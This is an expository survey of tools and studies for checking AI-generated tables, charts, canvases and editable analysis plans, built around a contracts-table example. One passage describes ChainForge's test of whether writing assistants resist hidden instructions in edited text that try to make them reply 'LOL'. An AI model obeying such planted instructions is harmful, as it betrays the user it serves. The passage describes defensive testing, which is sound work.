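In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) use the term co-audit for any experience in which a tool helps a person double-check AI-generated content. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop at Microsoft Research, so its design principles are expert opinion. They describe work with a model as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, the model responds, and the user audits the response. After the audit, the user may be satisfied, find a mistake, or realise that the request itself was wrong.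 Prompt-writing aids help at the start of the cycle, and co-audit tools help at the end.

They define a mistake as any part of a response that doesn't match the user's intent. This includes a column of end dates that agree with the contracts but aren't what the user wanted.

Their first principle is not to rely on the model alone to check its own output. They give the example of a lawyer who filed a court document containing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. They also recommend directing the user's attention to the most likely errors and reusing tools that people already have for checking human work. For example, if a model writes an ordinary spreadsheet formula, existing formula debuggers can help check it.

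The paper describes two Microsoft Research prototypes that ran inside Excel and used OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, to turn plain-language requests into Python code. The intended users couldn't be expected to read the code.

Grounded abstraction matching translates the code back into plain language. It works as follows:

1. The user types "calculate average monthly sales".
2. The model writes code that creates a new column by dividing the sales column by 12.
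3. The system turns the code into a description: "Create column monthly_sales_avg", then "Column sales divided by 12".
4. The user reads the description and can edit it, and the system changes the code to match.

The description exposes an assumption that the request left open. Dividing by 12 is right if each row holds a year's sales and wrong if it holds a month's, and a user who knows the data can tell which from the words alone. The description also shows the user how specific a request has to be for the system to carry it out reliably. This addresses what Subramonyam and colleagues call the instruction gap. (Other systems extend the idea to whole analyses, with steps that the user can edit.)

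ColDeco lets the user split a calculated column into helper columns, each with a description in plain language. In the paper's example, the generated code is supposed to build an abbreviation from the initials of first, middle and last names. One helper column joins the first two initials, and the next step adds the third. If the abbreviation is wrong, the user can look along the row for the step that introduced the error.

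In a second view, the software traces how values pass through the program and groups the rows that took the same route. In the example, the code returned an abbreviation for one group and wrongly returned a missing value for the other. Each group appears whole on one screen, so the user doesn't have to find a bad row by luck, but they still have to recognise that the result is wrong.

Gordon and colleagues present these tools as illustrations and give no detection rates. Judging by how the tools work, both might help with the notice deadlines if the model had written code that subtracted the notice period from the wrong column. Neither would help with Calder Freight's end date, because the code would be correct and the date would come from outside it. Co-audit tools for calculations check how data is processed, so they would miss the three contract values that were already wrong in the data.

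Gordon and colleagues warn that users may trust a co-audit tool too much if they don't know which errors it covers, or ignore it if it gives them too many things to verify. They suggest that the tool should show what it covers. In the contracts table, a green tick labelled "formula checked" would be accurate, but a plain green tick next to the total might lead the manager to think the amounts were right too.

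### Written challenges beside a shortlist

Some tasks involving tables have no single right answer. For example, the manager might ask the model to pick the five contracts most worth renegotiating, with a reason for each. The model could choose poorly even if every fact in the shortlist is correct.

In 2025, Ian Drosos and colleagues studied what they call provocations as a way to help with such tasks. A provocation is a short written criticism of an AI-made shortlist, or a suggested alternative, shown beside the list. One next to Calder Freight might point out that the ranking is based only on the annual amount and leaves out how soon each contract ends. In their small study, provocations could lead people to think more critically about the shortlist.

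In the formula for when to check, a provocation mainly raises the user's estimate of the chance that something is wrong. If it names a specific weakness, it also makes checking easier by showing the user where to look. But the user can ignore it, and after 20 similar remarks many people probably would. A model-written critique can also be wrong, in which case the manager may look for a problem that doesn't exist. And because a shortlist has no single correct answer, more critical thinking can't be equated with a higher rate of detecting errors.

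### People correcting extracted tables and charts

A person has to find out what is wrong with a table before repairing it. Two recent studies of how people correct extracted data both removed much of the difficulty of this step.

Mehrotra and colleagues at Microsoft built TEN, a system that rebuilds tables from text that has lost its layout, as often happens when someone copies a table out of a PDF. A model drafts the table, and then a program checks it against fixed rules. The program flags columns that mix dates with other text, cells that seem to contain two numbers, numbers such as 12,345 that have split at the comma, unmatched brackets and empty rows. It also measures how much of the source text is missing from the table and how much of the table has no match in the source. A second model turns the findings into instructions, which the first model uses to redo the table.

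Twenty-one regular spreadsheet users compared TEN's tables with those of a slightly weaker version of the system. In each session, they saw the true table and edited two extracted ones to match it. They rated TEN's tables more accurate (an average of 4.97 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale). Their ratings of the effort needed to verify the tables (5.45 and 5.30) and to fix them (5.68 and 5.25) didn't differ significantly, although the paper's abstract presents TEN as the preferred system on both counts. The researchers suggest that the two versions caused different work. TEN's tables often needed realigning, and the weaker version's were often missing data.

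A more accurate table may not be much less work to check. The study can't show how many errors people would miss in ordinary use, because its participants had the right answers in front of them.

TEN's rules suggest what automatic checks could do for the contracts. The pattern rules would pass both Calder Freight's date, which is a valid date in a column of dates, and Novak Tools' amount, which has the same form as the amounts around it. Comparing the table with the source is more likely to catch Linden Cleaning's error, the one that would take the manager longest to find by hand, because "up to 3% a year" appears nowhere in the contract. But the comparison would also flag "None", which the contract doesn't contain either, and any correct answer in the model's own words, so it suits tables that copy their source word for word.

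Researchers often need the numbers behind a chart published without its data. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models that accept images could turn charts into tables, and found that the tables had the right form much more often than the right contents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, got the rows, columns and headings right for 194 of 200 charts. In a separate test on charts without printed values, its numbers were off by about 7 per cent on average, compared with under 2 per cent when the values were printed.

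This combination is bad for oversight because people easily notice a missing column but hardly ever notice a wrong number. One of the five practitioners interviewed could tell whether data was missing but had no way to confirm the values. Another had often seen a model repeat one value in several consecutive cells. Across the models tested, values that came later in the output also tended to have larger errors. If the same is true of other long tables, someone who checks only the first few rows is probably checking the most accurate ones.

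He and colleagues then built a correction screen for a model they had trained themselves. The user marks reference points to align the axes, and the software draws each extracted value on the chart as a movable marker. If a value is wrong, its marker sits off the bar or line, and the user drags it into place. Twelve people corrected 24 charts each. Charts with six values took 31 seconds on average and charts with 15 took 33, because most of the time went on aligning the axes.

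The manager with the contracts needs two minutes for each value because the evidence is in another file, while the chart readers needed about two seconds because the software had put each value on top of its evidence. Charts are an unusually good case, since a number corresponds to a position and people can judge a position quickly by eye. A notice period can't be laid over a clause in the same way. The result also covers only speed, because participants could go on to the next chart only after an experimenter had confirmed that every value was accurate. The study doesn't show how many errors they would have left in on their own.

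### How often models get a whole workbook right

Even at the 97 per cent accuracy assumed for the contracts table, a completely correct table would be rare. If errors are independent, the chance that all the values in a 100-value table are right is 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent.

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheets, shows the same gap between per-cell and whole-file accuracy. Financial experts built its 321 tasks from company reports and filings. The average file has about 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to nearly 600 cells. Each result gets two scores. The first is the share of the cells needing changes that ended up with the right value. The second counts a task as a success only if every cell in the file is right, including those the model should have left alone.

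The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, got these results:

| Task | Number of tasks | Cells to change, on average | Cells right | Whole file right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 66 | 92% | 53% |
| Building a financial model | 100 | 1,165 | 90% | 34% |
| Finding and repairing errors | 100 | 657 | 50% | 12% |

Its overall accuracy was 34.89 per cent, or about 33 per cent without the 24 chart tasks, which another model marked against a list of criteria. GPT-5.2 reached 26.79 per cent overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.68 per cent. Spreadsheet products such as Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel did no better than the models in the researchers' own set-up, though the comparison covered only 30 tasks. The models failed mostly because they didn't inspect the file thoroughly enough or changed the wrong cells.

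Under the whole-file score, a file with one wrong cell out of 600 fails, even though it might save an analyst most of a day's work. But the analyst doesn't know which cell is wrong. A file that is 90 per cent right may be harder to use safely than an obviously broken one, because the analyst has to find the wrong values among correct ones that look just like them.

The repair tasks are relevant to oversight because they resemble asking a model to check a spreadsheet. The instructions didn't name the type of error or its location. Claude Opus 4.6 restored about half of the affected cells and returned a fully correct file 12 times in 100. This result supports Gordon and colleagues' advice against relying on the model alone, although a model that finds half the errors can still help a person who keeps looking for the rest.

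These scores are for models from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. *SPREADSHEETBENCH* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the original benchmark, used 912 questions from Excel forums, and models at the time scored between 0.05 and 23.65 per cent. The newer tasks are much larger, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't measure progress directly.

### Human error and the look of a grid

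People also make mistakes in spreadsheets. Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, found that most working spreadsheets examined by auditors contained errors, and that people inspecting a spreadsheet alone missed many errors. Mehrotra and colleagues cite earlier research that found error rates of 1 to 5 per cent for copying data by hand, and 2.3 to 26.9 per cent for transcription in clinical studies.

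By this standard, three wrong values in 100 is an ordinary result. If an assistant had typed the contracts table, the manager might have found about as many errors. The case for caution therefore rests on more than the model's error rate. An assistant who types a table has opened all 20 contracts, may remember that one of them was odd, and can tell the manager. People and models also make different kinds of errors. Someone who copies a table by hand may swap two digits or skip a line, but is unlikely to make up a price-increase clause. A manager who has learned to look for typing errors may miss a made-up clause.

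Critics also object that a tidy grid makes values look more certain than they are. In a chat, the model might write that a contract "appears to end in March, unless the amendment applies". A date column has no room for the caveat, so the cell contains only a date. All 100 cells then look the same, whether the model copied the value from a clear sentence or guessed it. The chart study gives the objection some support, since its tables were nearly always well formed but the numbers in them were often wrong. It didn't test whether the neat format made people more trusting.

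The grid offers a partial remedy. Each value has its own cell, so the manager can record what has happened to it, for example by colouring the cell green once somebody has compared the value with the contract. If 30 of the 100 cells were green after an hour, a colleague who opened the file could see which 70 values nobody had checked.

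## Freeform canvases: outputs arranged in space

On a canvas, the purchasing manager can keep three versions of an answer next to each other, along with the prompts that produced them, whereas a spreadsheet has one row per contract and one cell per answer. The canvas makes outputs easier to compare and trace to their prompts, but it also gives the manager more of them to check.

### Nodes, links and branches

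A canvas is a large surface that the user can move across and zoom in on, like a digital whiteboard. Prompts and outputs sit on it in boxes called nodes. When the user runs a prompt, the software puts the model's reply in a new node and links it to the prompt. The links record provenance, so the user can trace an output back to its prompt and to the earlier outputs it came from.

If the manager likes a summary but wants to try a stricter reading of "end date", they can start a branch, which is a second line of work from the same node. The first summary stays where it is, and the manager can put the two side by side. Some canvases can also merge nodes. *VisCanvas* (Ueno, Danzy and colleagues, 2026) presents a canvas for making charts with a model. The user picks two charts, and the software prompts the model to find the data they share and draw one chart that compares them. The merged chart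 is a new output, so it can contain an error that neither original had. Another command inserts a chart between two linked ones, and its built-in prompt includes an instruction to identify potential causal or correlational relationships. The model will probably produce such a relationship whether or not the data support it.

Users can't tell from a link between two boxes how much of the earlier work the model received, because canvases differ in what they send. In a chat, the software sends the whole transcript, but canvas developers have to decide what to include. In CanvasConvo, the system behind the field study *Conversations in Space*, a new branch starts with a copy of the conversation up to the message where the user created the branch. VisCanvas keeps no running conversation. With each request, it sends a summary of the data, the user's instruction and any charts earlier in the chain.

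Canvases also differ in what happens to old content. *VoCa* (Ge, He et al., 2026), a study of a voice assistant that draws while it talks, distinguishes between appending, revising, versioning and branching. If the manager corrects a date, appending puts the correction next to the old date, and revising leaves only the new one. Versioning keeps the old date as a past state, and branching keeps both dates as alternatives to develop further. Branching is useful for exploring ideas but awkward for facts, since only one of the dates can be right.

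### Arrangements and regenerating graphs

On some canvases, an output's position reflects only how the user arranged it. Sensecape (Suh, Min and colleagues, 2023), designed for researching complicated topics, lets users drag, group and connect nodes as they like, and moving a node doesn't change the text.

Other canvases are node graphs, in which links carry content from one node to the next. When someone changes a prompt in VisCanvas, the software regenerates that prompt's chart and then updates every chart downstream. This resembles recalculation in a spreadsheet, except that a model produces the new results, so they can also differ in ways unrelated to the change.

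The software can choose the positions too. *Luminate* (2023) describes a canvas for creative writing that generates dozens of versions of a text and sorts them along dimensions such as mood and tone. A model first lists the dimensions that matter for the task, with several possible values for each. For each version, the software picks a random value for every dimension and prompts the model for a text that fits the combination. A poem's position reflects the values the software requested, so a poem in the "somber" column may be cheerful.

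### Four branches of contracts

Suppose the manager puts the 20 contracts on a canvas and sorts them into four groups: five for transport, six for equipment, four for print and packaging, and five for site services. Each group gets its own branch, with one node for the extracted values and another for a short summary. A final node merges the four summaries into the briefing.

The links show that all four groups fed into the briefing, but they don't reveal that its total is wrong, because the two missing contracts belong to groups that are properly linked. If each summary has a subtotal, the manager can check the briefing's total by adding four numbers instead of 20. Even if the totals match, the model may have dropped the contracts earlier, when it summarized the groups.

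The branches can also contradict each other. The transport branch gives 31 March 2027 as the end date of Calder Freight's contract. Suppose a warehouse contract in the site services branch refers to that agreement, and its summary gives the end date as 30 June. With the two nodes next to each other, the manager can see that one of the dates must be wrong and find out which by checking the contract for two minutes. The contradiction is a much better guide to what to check than picking outputs at random. In a chat, the two statements could be ten messages apart.

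Suppose the manager misses the contradiction and starts two more branches from the transport node, one for a calendar of cancellation deadlines and one for a renegotiation plan. Both copy the wrong date. The calendar puts Calder Freight's deadline three months too early, and the plan treats the contract as urgent. Three nodes now show March and one shows June, so a manager who goes with the majority will choose the wrong date. The three are only one piece of evidence, since two of them got the date from the third. The manager can find this out by following the links back, but the matching dates give no reason to do so.

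The effect of a correction depends on the kind of canvas. If the manager fixes the date on a canvas without regeneration, the calendar and the plan keep the old date until somebody edits them. The same is true in CanvasConvo, where a branch copies the original thread and doesn't receive corrections made there later. In a regenerating graph, the calendar and the plan both update, but the model also rewrites everything else in them, so the manager has to recheck any other deadlines already checked in the calendar. If the manager rewrites the first prompt, all 100 values need a new check, as they do after an edit to the first message in a chat.

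### What zooming out hides

Forty nodes of full text don't fit on a screen at a readable size. Most of these systems therefore use semantic zoom, which shows less detail as the user zooms out instead of shrinking the same text. Luminate goes from the full text to a summary, then to keywords, a title and finally a dot. Sensecape goes from the full text to a summary of each paragraph, then to a single summary and finally to keywords.

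In both systems, the software sends each answer back to the model and asks for a shorter version. Someone looking at the canvas from a distance is therefore reading model-written summaries, which may contain mistakes of their own. VisCanvas is safer in this respect because its middle level shows a chart's title and the names of its data columns, so a user can spot a chart of the wrong column without opening it.

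Zooming out would hide most of what the manager needs to check in the contracts. At the keyword level, the two contradictory nodes about Calder Freight might both read "Calder Freight, end date", which would hide the contradiction. A summary might omit the dates, or drop a caveat as a date cell does. The errors in the contracts table are in details such as a month or a currency sign, which a summary leaves out first.

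People use semantic zoom often. Participants in the Sensecape study used it 12.6 times per session on average, and nearly all agreed that it helped them manage complex information. In the CanvasConvo logs, the 24 participants zoomed 881 times and selected nodes 246 times. These counts don't measure how often people accepted something they had read only in condensed form.

### A node graph for testing prompts

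*ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) uses a node graph for a more specialised purpose, to test how a prompt behaves across many inputs and models. Input nodes hold texts or tables. Prompt nodes insert them into a template and send the completed prompts to one or more models. Evaluator nodes score the replies, and a final type of node plots the scores.

In their main example, a developer wants to know whether an AI writing assistant can resist instructions hidden in the text it is supposed to edit. The developer enters three editing commands and four malicious texts that try to make the model reply with "LOL". The number of replies is roughly

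prompts × models × replies per prompt

so 12 prompts, four models and three replies each produce 144 replies. An evaluator checks whether each one starts with "LOL", and the plot shows which model resisted best. Two users called the resulting mass of outputs the "multiverse problem".

ChainForge, unlike the other canvases here, can mark failed outputs in red. Before processing the full set of contracts, the manager could read five, enter their true end dates in a table and try three wordings of the question on each, with three replies per wording. An evaluator then compares each of the 45 replies with the true date. If one wording keeps producing the end of the first term instead of the date after renewal, the manager will see a run of red and can drop that wording. But this only tests the prompt, so it wouldn't catch Calder Freight's wrong date unless that contract was one of the five.

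An evaluator's usefulness also depends on its rule. Arawjo and colleagues watched 21 people use ChainForge in the lab and interviewed eight who had already used it for their own projects. People's first automatic checks were often coarse, for example testing whether a reply had the right format instead of whether it was true. About half of the people in the lab, especially those with little experience, never set up automatic checks and kept trying prompts and reading the replies. Programmers and people who audited models quickly moved on to evaluators.

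ChainForge also stores every reply. When the user changes something and runs the graph again, it sends only the prompts that have no stored reply. If a regenerating canvas did this for the contracts, a change to the equipment branch would leave the transport values as they were, and any checks the manager had made of them would still hold.

### What people did with more space

Suh and colleagues compared Sensecape with a strong baseline, a chat window beside a plain canvas where people could drag pieces of the model's answers. Twelve participants spent 20 minutes with each system, preparing for a talk on the future of work or on global warming and the economy. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

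| Average per person | Chat beside a plain canvas | Sensecape |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Nodes created | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| Concepts on the canvas | 22.8 | 68.3 |
| Levels in the hierarchy of topics | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Returns to earlier material | 0.7 | 12.8 |

The last three differences were statistically significant. Part of the tripling in concepts may reflect where the text appeared, because the researchers counted distinct technical terms on the canvas. In Sensecape, the model's answers appear there automatically, and one button adds 25 generated questions at once. In the baseline, the canvas held only what people had moved over or written themselves. The returns to earlier material are more relevant to oversight, because people have to look at an output again to reconsider it. However, participants had no sources to check it against, because Suh and colleagues left out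 links to avoid distracting them. They say that a version for real use would need some way of verifying the model's claims.

The Luminate study had no baseline. Fourteen professional writers used the system for 25 minutes each on tasks such as short stories, poems and advertising copy, with a model that predates GPT-4. They gave it an average of 82 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire about support for creativity, and all of them agreed that it helped them discover new content. Each prompt produced 40 texts and writers averaged 4.3 prompts, so a writer would have had about 170 texts to choose from. The average writer looked at 14. The 170 texts are themselves a small sample, since the settings allowed up to about four million combinations of values.

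The VisCanvas study provides the closest comparison with chat. Twenty graduate students in computer science explored one dataset on the canvas and another in a chat that had the same suggestions and chart-editing tools. They had up to 20 minutes for each and had to bookmark at least four insights.

The canvas changed how people worked. In the chat, eight of the 20 followed a single line of questions, while on the canvas only one did. Nine people on the canvas combined straight lines with branching, compared with four in the chat. But they didn't make significantly more charts (8.95 on average, against 7.95 in the chat) or look at more combinations of variables (7.9, against 8.4). Ueno and colleagues describe the canvas as encouraging "more diverse data interaction", which fits the structure of people's exploration better than its extent. Only two of the 91 branches that led to a chart came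 from merging.

Workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the two interfaces, although 20 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. For open-ended exploration, 14 of the 20 leaned towards the canvas. For answering a specific question, ten preferred the chat and eight the canvas. The manager does both kinds of task. Looking for contracts worth renegotiating is exploration, while finding out when Calder Freight's contract ends means answering a specific question.

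These studies offer evidence about how widely people explore and what they like, but none counted how many errors people caught. In the VisCanvas study, a participant succeeded by making four charts, and a model succeeded if its chart code ran without an error message. That happened about 96 per cent of the time, but code that runs can still plot the wrong column. Participants felt equally confident in the thoroughness of their analysis with both interfaces, but the researchers didn't report whether participants' bookmarked insights were true.

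### Losing the way and losing the context

The CanvasConvo study is the best evidence of what people do when they can choose between a chat and a canvas in their own work. Over the five days, 47 per cent of the recorded actions were in the chat and 28 per cent were on the canvas. The 24 participants created 79 branches and opened branches 93 times, but the second number includes first-time openings, so it doesn't show that people often returned to a branch. In the questionnaire, 96 per cent found it easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation, but there was no comparison group, and nearly all the participants were experienced users of language models.

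People had trouble switching views, and some kept scrolling up through the chat out of habit. In the Sensecape study, a few participants were overwhelmed by the hierarchy view, which stacks canvases for broad topics above canvases for narrower ones. One of them said, "I think we are not meant to think in three dimensions." Participants also rated the baseline slightly easier to navigate than Sensecape.

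Not knowing what a branch contains is a more serious problem for oversight. "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know," said one CanvasConvo user, a generative AI researcher who rated himself an expert. Several others were also unsure, even though the branches worked as intended. In the contracts example, a manager might be unable to tell whether a branch includes Calder Freight's corrected date. They may check it needlessly or, worse, assume the correction is there. The researchers suggest marking the history that a branch shares with its parent, or giving each branch a summary of what it has inherited. Marking the history would be better for checking, since a summary could leave out the correction the manager is looking for.

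CanvasConvo also couldn't merge branches, so participants who followed two ideas separately had to combine the results themselves. One participant asked for a way to merge them in the tool. Combining results by hand is slower, but the person reads both before they become one text.

### More to compare and more to check

One argument for canvases is that chats make it hard to explore alternatives. Before building CanvasConvo, its designers interviewed eight people who used language models intensively for work. Seven had trouble trying out an alternative without losing their context or cluttering the conversation, and one habitually kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open. A canvas keeps the alternatives in view together with their common starting point. A participant in the VisCanvas study liked being able to see "where I have been and where I am going". In the chat, they had to scroll through the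 history to see this.

Seeing alternatives may also help people judge an output. A single fluent briefing gives the manager nothing to compare it with, which is the gap in expectations that Subramonyam and colleagues worry about. If two briefings treat renewals differently, the manager can see that the model had to settle on a reading of "end date", and so has a reason to check and knows where to look. Some tools extend this by automatically comparing the wording of many answers. But comparison only reveals errors that the versions don't share, so if every branch starts from the same misread contract, the briefings will all look consistent.

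A canvas can produce more material than anyone will read. The Luminate writers saw about one text in 12, which did no harm because a writer only needs one good idea. Reading so few would be risky with the contracts. A manager who generates five briefings and keeps one only has to check that one. But if the calendar, the plan and the briefing are all going to colleagues, each needs its own check, and an error in the transport node can turn up in all three.

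A canvas also has no set reading order. Someone checking a document or a table starts at the top and knows they have finished when they reach the end. On a canvas, the manager may check the transport branch twice and miss the print and packaging branch because it's off the screen. Zooming out brings the missing branch into view but hides its values.

These canvases also don't show what somebody has already checked. Luminate and VisCanvas have bookmarks, and CanvasConvo has sticky notes. A bookmark usually means someone found an output interesting, though a colleague might take it as approval. The manager could write "checked" on a note or colour the node green, as with the cells of the spreadsheet. In a regenerating graph, the software would have to remove the colour whenever it replaced the node's content. Otherwise a green node could contain a date that nobody has compared with the contract.

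## Plans, assumptions and intermediate steps that the user can edit

A canvas links an output to its prompt, but not to the choices the model made in between. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from online retail. A seller asks an AI assistant how many items bought in November were returned, and it answers five. The seller wanted the number of different products, which was two, but the assistant counted units. Its arithmetic is correct, so redoing the sum wouldn't expose the mistake.

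Because the model gave a finished answer, the seller never had to choose between products and units and may not realise there was a choice. An interface can show such choices by having the model write down its assumptions and plan and letting the user change them before the model continues.

### One wrong assumption about currency

Suppose the model treats every amount in the contracts as dollars. As before, the €50,000 for Novak Tools counts as $50,000, and the total comes out too low. If the interface shows the work in stages, the purchasing manager has several chances to stop the error:

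| Stage | What the manager sees | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | "All annual amounts are in US dollars" | Change it to "Use the currency in each contract and convert to dollars" |
| Plan | "Take the annual amounts, remove the currency symbols, add the amounts" | Replace the removal of symbols with a conversion |
| Code | A line that deletes both $ and € | Rewrite the line or ask the model to |
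| Intermediate table | "€50,000" in one column and "50,000" in the next | Correct the row for Novak Tools |
| Briefing | A total in dollars | Nothing, unless the total looks odd |

The manager can catch the error most easily by checking the assumption. Reading that one line takes a few seconds and covers all 20 amounts, while checking each amount against its contract would take 40 minutes. The manager doesn't have to know which supplier charges in euros, only that one of them might.

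But this works only if the model lists the assumption. It may leave out one as basic as currency, and a list of eight sensible assumptions gives the manager no reason to look for a ninth. The list also doesn't help with Calder Freight's end date, which the model got wrong by misreading one contract rather than by making a general assumption it could have listed.

### Chains of prompts

The idea of editable steps goes back to Wu, Terry and Cai (2021), in *AI Chains*. A chain divides a task into steps, each of which is a separate run of the model, and the output of one step becomes input for the next. One of their chains turns blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into friendly advice:

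1. The model splits the feedback into separate problems, such as too much text on the slides.
2. It suggests improvements for each problem in a separate run.
3. It combines the problems and suggestions into one paragraph.

The user can edit any step's output or prompt, or rearrange the chain. If the user deletes a suggestion after the second step, the model does not receive it in the third.

Twenty people at a large software company either rewrote this feedback or made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Each did the task once with a chain and once with a single text box, using the same model, LaMDA. Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced each result preferred the chain's results in 85 and 80 per cent of the comparisons. Participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. The time they took didn't differ significantly.

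The chain also changed how people steered the model. With the text box, they reran the same prompt 51 per cent of the time, hoping for a better result, compared with 36 per cent with the chain. Of the edits they made, 77 per cent in the chain refined the model's output, compared with 41 per cent in the text box, where people more often threw the output away or wrote their own. Still, nine participants found chains more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how a change to one step would affect the final result.

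Neither task had a single right answer, so the raters' preferences don't show whether people caught more errors. Part of the gain in quality also came about because the models of 2021 did badly when one prompt contained several demands. A current model could probably rewrite the feedback in one run. That weakens the case for chains as a way to improve the model's output, but users still need to see the intermediate steps.

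### Stepwise and phasewise versions

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) first studied what people struggle with by watching 15 experienced analysts from their own research institute use ChatGPT with a plug-in that ran code. Of the 301 prompts, 106 steered the model, 76 explored the data, 57 helped with verification and 21 asked for explanations. In 36 prompts, the analysts corrected an assumption the model had made.

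People often had to work out the model's assumptions from the code. A typical reply contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and after about 20 replies people lost track of what the model had assumed. Some wanted an undo button but didn't have one, so they typed requests such as "undo the last step".

The researchers then built three versions of an analysis tool, all using GPT-4 Turbo:

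- In the conversational version, the model lists its assumptions and immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. The user can edit neither the assumptions nor the code, and steers with further prompts.
- The phasewise version goes through the whole task in three phases. It shows the assumptions about each relevant column and about the output, then a plan, then the code. The user can edit each phase before starting the next.
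- The stepwise version divides the task into small goals, such as cleaning one column. For each goal, the user edits the assumptions and actions, the code runs, and the next goal appears.

In the phasewise version, the manager would see the currency assumption at the start, along with the assumptions about dates and notice periods. In the stepwise version, the manager would see it only when the model reached the amounts, but would have less to read around it and could look at the cleaned amounts before the model added them up.

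Eighteen people who knew Python well used all three versions, doing two tasks in each with a limit of 15 minutes per task. The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that the model failed every task in all ten trial runs of each version, and each task had two problems to fix. In one task, which asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, the model overlooked the sub-brands and mishandled the ratings column. When participants said they had finished, the experimenter checked the result and gave a hint if a problem remained.

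| | Conversational | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Times people said they had finished but hadn't | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average time | About 9 minutes | About 11 minutes | About 10 minutes |

The differences in time and premature finishes were not significant, and too few tasks went uncompleted for a statistical test. In the questionnaires, people reported feeling significantly more in control with both new versions, and found it easier to step in and to verify the result. They didn't find steering easier overall, and the phasewise version overwhelmed them more than the conversational one.

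### Feeling in control and finding the errors

Task success could hardly have differed between the versions, because the experimenter told people about the errors they had missed, and they went on to complete 101 of the 108 tasks. Premature finishes are a better measure of verification, because in those cases people would have left errors in. There were 13 in 36 tasks with the conversational version (36 per cent) and eight in 36 with the stepwise version (22 per cent).

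That difference would be well worth having if it were real, but a rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent gives a range from 35 percentage points in favour of the stepwise version to seven points in favour of the conversational one. The researchers would have needed about 160 tasks per version, or about 80 people doing two tasks in each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 14 points. A study of 18 people can reveal a strong preference, especially when everyone tries all the versions, but it can't establish whether editable assumptions improve verification or leave it unchanged.

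The sense of control may also have come from the editable code or the side panel for questions about the code or data, rather than from the assumptions. Both new versions had these features, and the conversational version had neither. Several participants were annoyed that they couldn't fix a line of code in the conversational version. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that future work should measure actual control. Ratings can't substitute for that measurement or for a detection rate.

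In all three versions, participants verified mainly by reading code and looking at the tables it produced. That may explain why the results were so close, since these participants could do both. A manager who can't read code would depend more on the written assumptions, and might gain more from them or be more easily misled by them.

Being able to edit early steps was also of limited use. Many participants understandably wanted to see a result before they changed anything. The manager, for example, may not think about currency until a total looks wrong. By then, the manager may have edited the code by hand, and changing an earlier assumption makes the software regenerate everything below it without those edits. Some participants left assumptions alone for this reason. The researchers suggest running the whole task first and then letting users inspect and correct the steps. Users would then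 see a result before changing anything, but changing an assumption would still erase their manual edits to the code below it.

### Following the procedure or inspecting the data

Gu and colleagues looked more closely at how people verify an analysis. They gave 22 analysts at a large software company a screen with an explanation and code from OpenAI's Code Interpreter on one side and the original, intermediate and final tables on the other. Most of the AI's answers contained an error. The analysts couldn't ask it further questions, so they had to judge each answer from what was on the screen.

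Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways that analysts check an AI's work. They can follow the procedure, reading the explanation and code to find out what the AI did, or inspect the data, looking at the tables to see whether the values make sense. In 41 of 52 checks, analysts began with the procedure. On 17 of the 31 occasions when they noticed a possible problem but hadn't yet confirmed it, they turned to the data. One analyst, for example, noticed that the AI hadn't considered "Nivea Men" as a brand, and then filtered the original table to look at those products.

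The contracts need both kinds of check. The manager can spot the dollar assumption by reading the procedure, because removing the euro sign is plainly a mistake. Reading the procedure won't reveal the error in Calder Freight's end date, because "take the end date from each contract" is a good instruction. To find that error, the manager has to compare the date in the table with the contract.

Tracing the AI's steps can also lead people to accept an error. On the question about November returns, one analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like. The analyst accepted the AI's answer because it matched, but the match showed only that the AI had carried out the steps it described.

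People often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions clearly. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it assumed the column "2021" held each hotel's rank that year, and two analysts saw that this was wrong. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The analysts had also just done a practice task with a planted mistake, so they were probably more watchful than usual.

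### Plans that an agent carries out

An agent may book a flight or move money, so an error in its plan can do harm before anyone sees a finished result. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether letting people edit the plan first helps. Their 248 participants worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as setting an alarm. About half of the participants could edit the plan. Separately, about half could correct or replace each action as the agent went along. The discussion of agents covers approvals during longer tasks.

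The agent's plans were good for three tasks and flawed for the other three. These are the shares of correct results for three of the tasks and for all six:

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting and changing alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
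| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second transaction unless someone split the step. Few people did this correctly. The alarm plan needed no changes, and people who edited it tended to make it worse. The trip plan was also fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only while the agent was carrying out the plan. Overall, involving people did not consistently improve accuracy, and it made the work more demanding for them.

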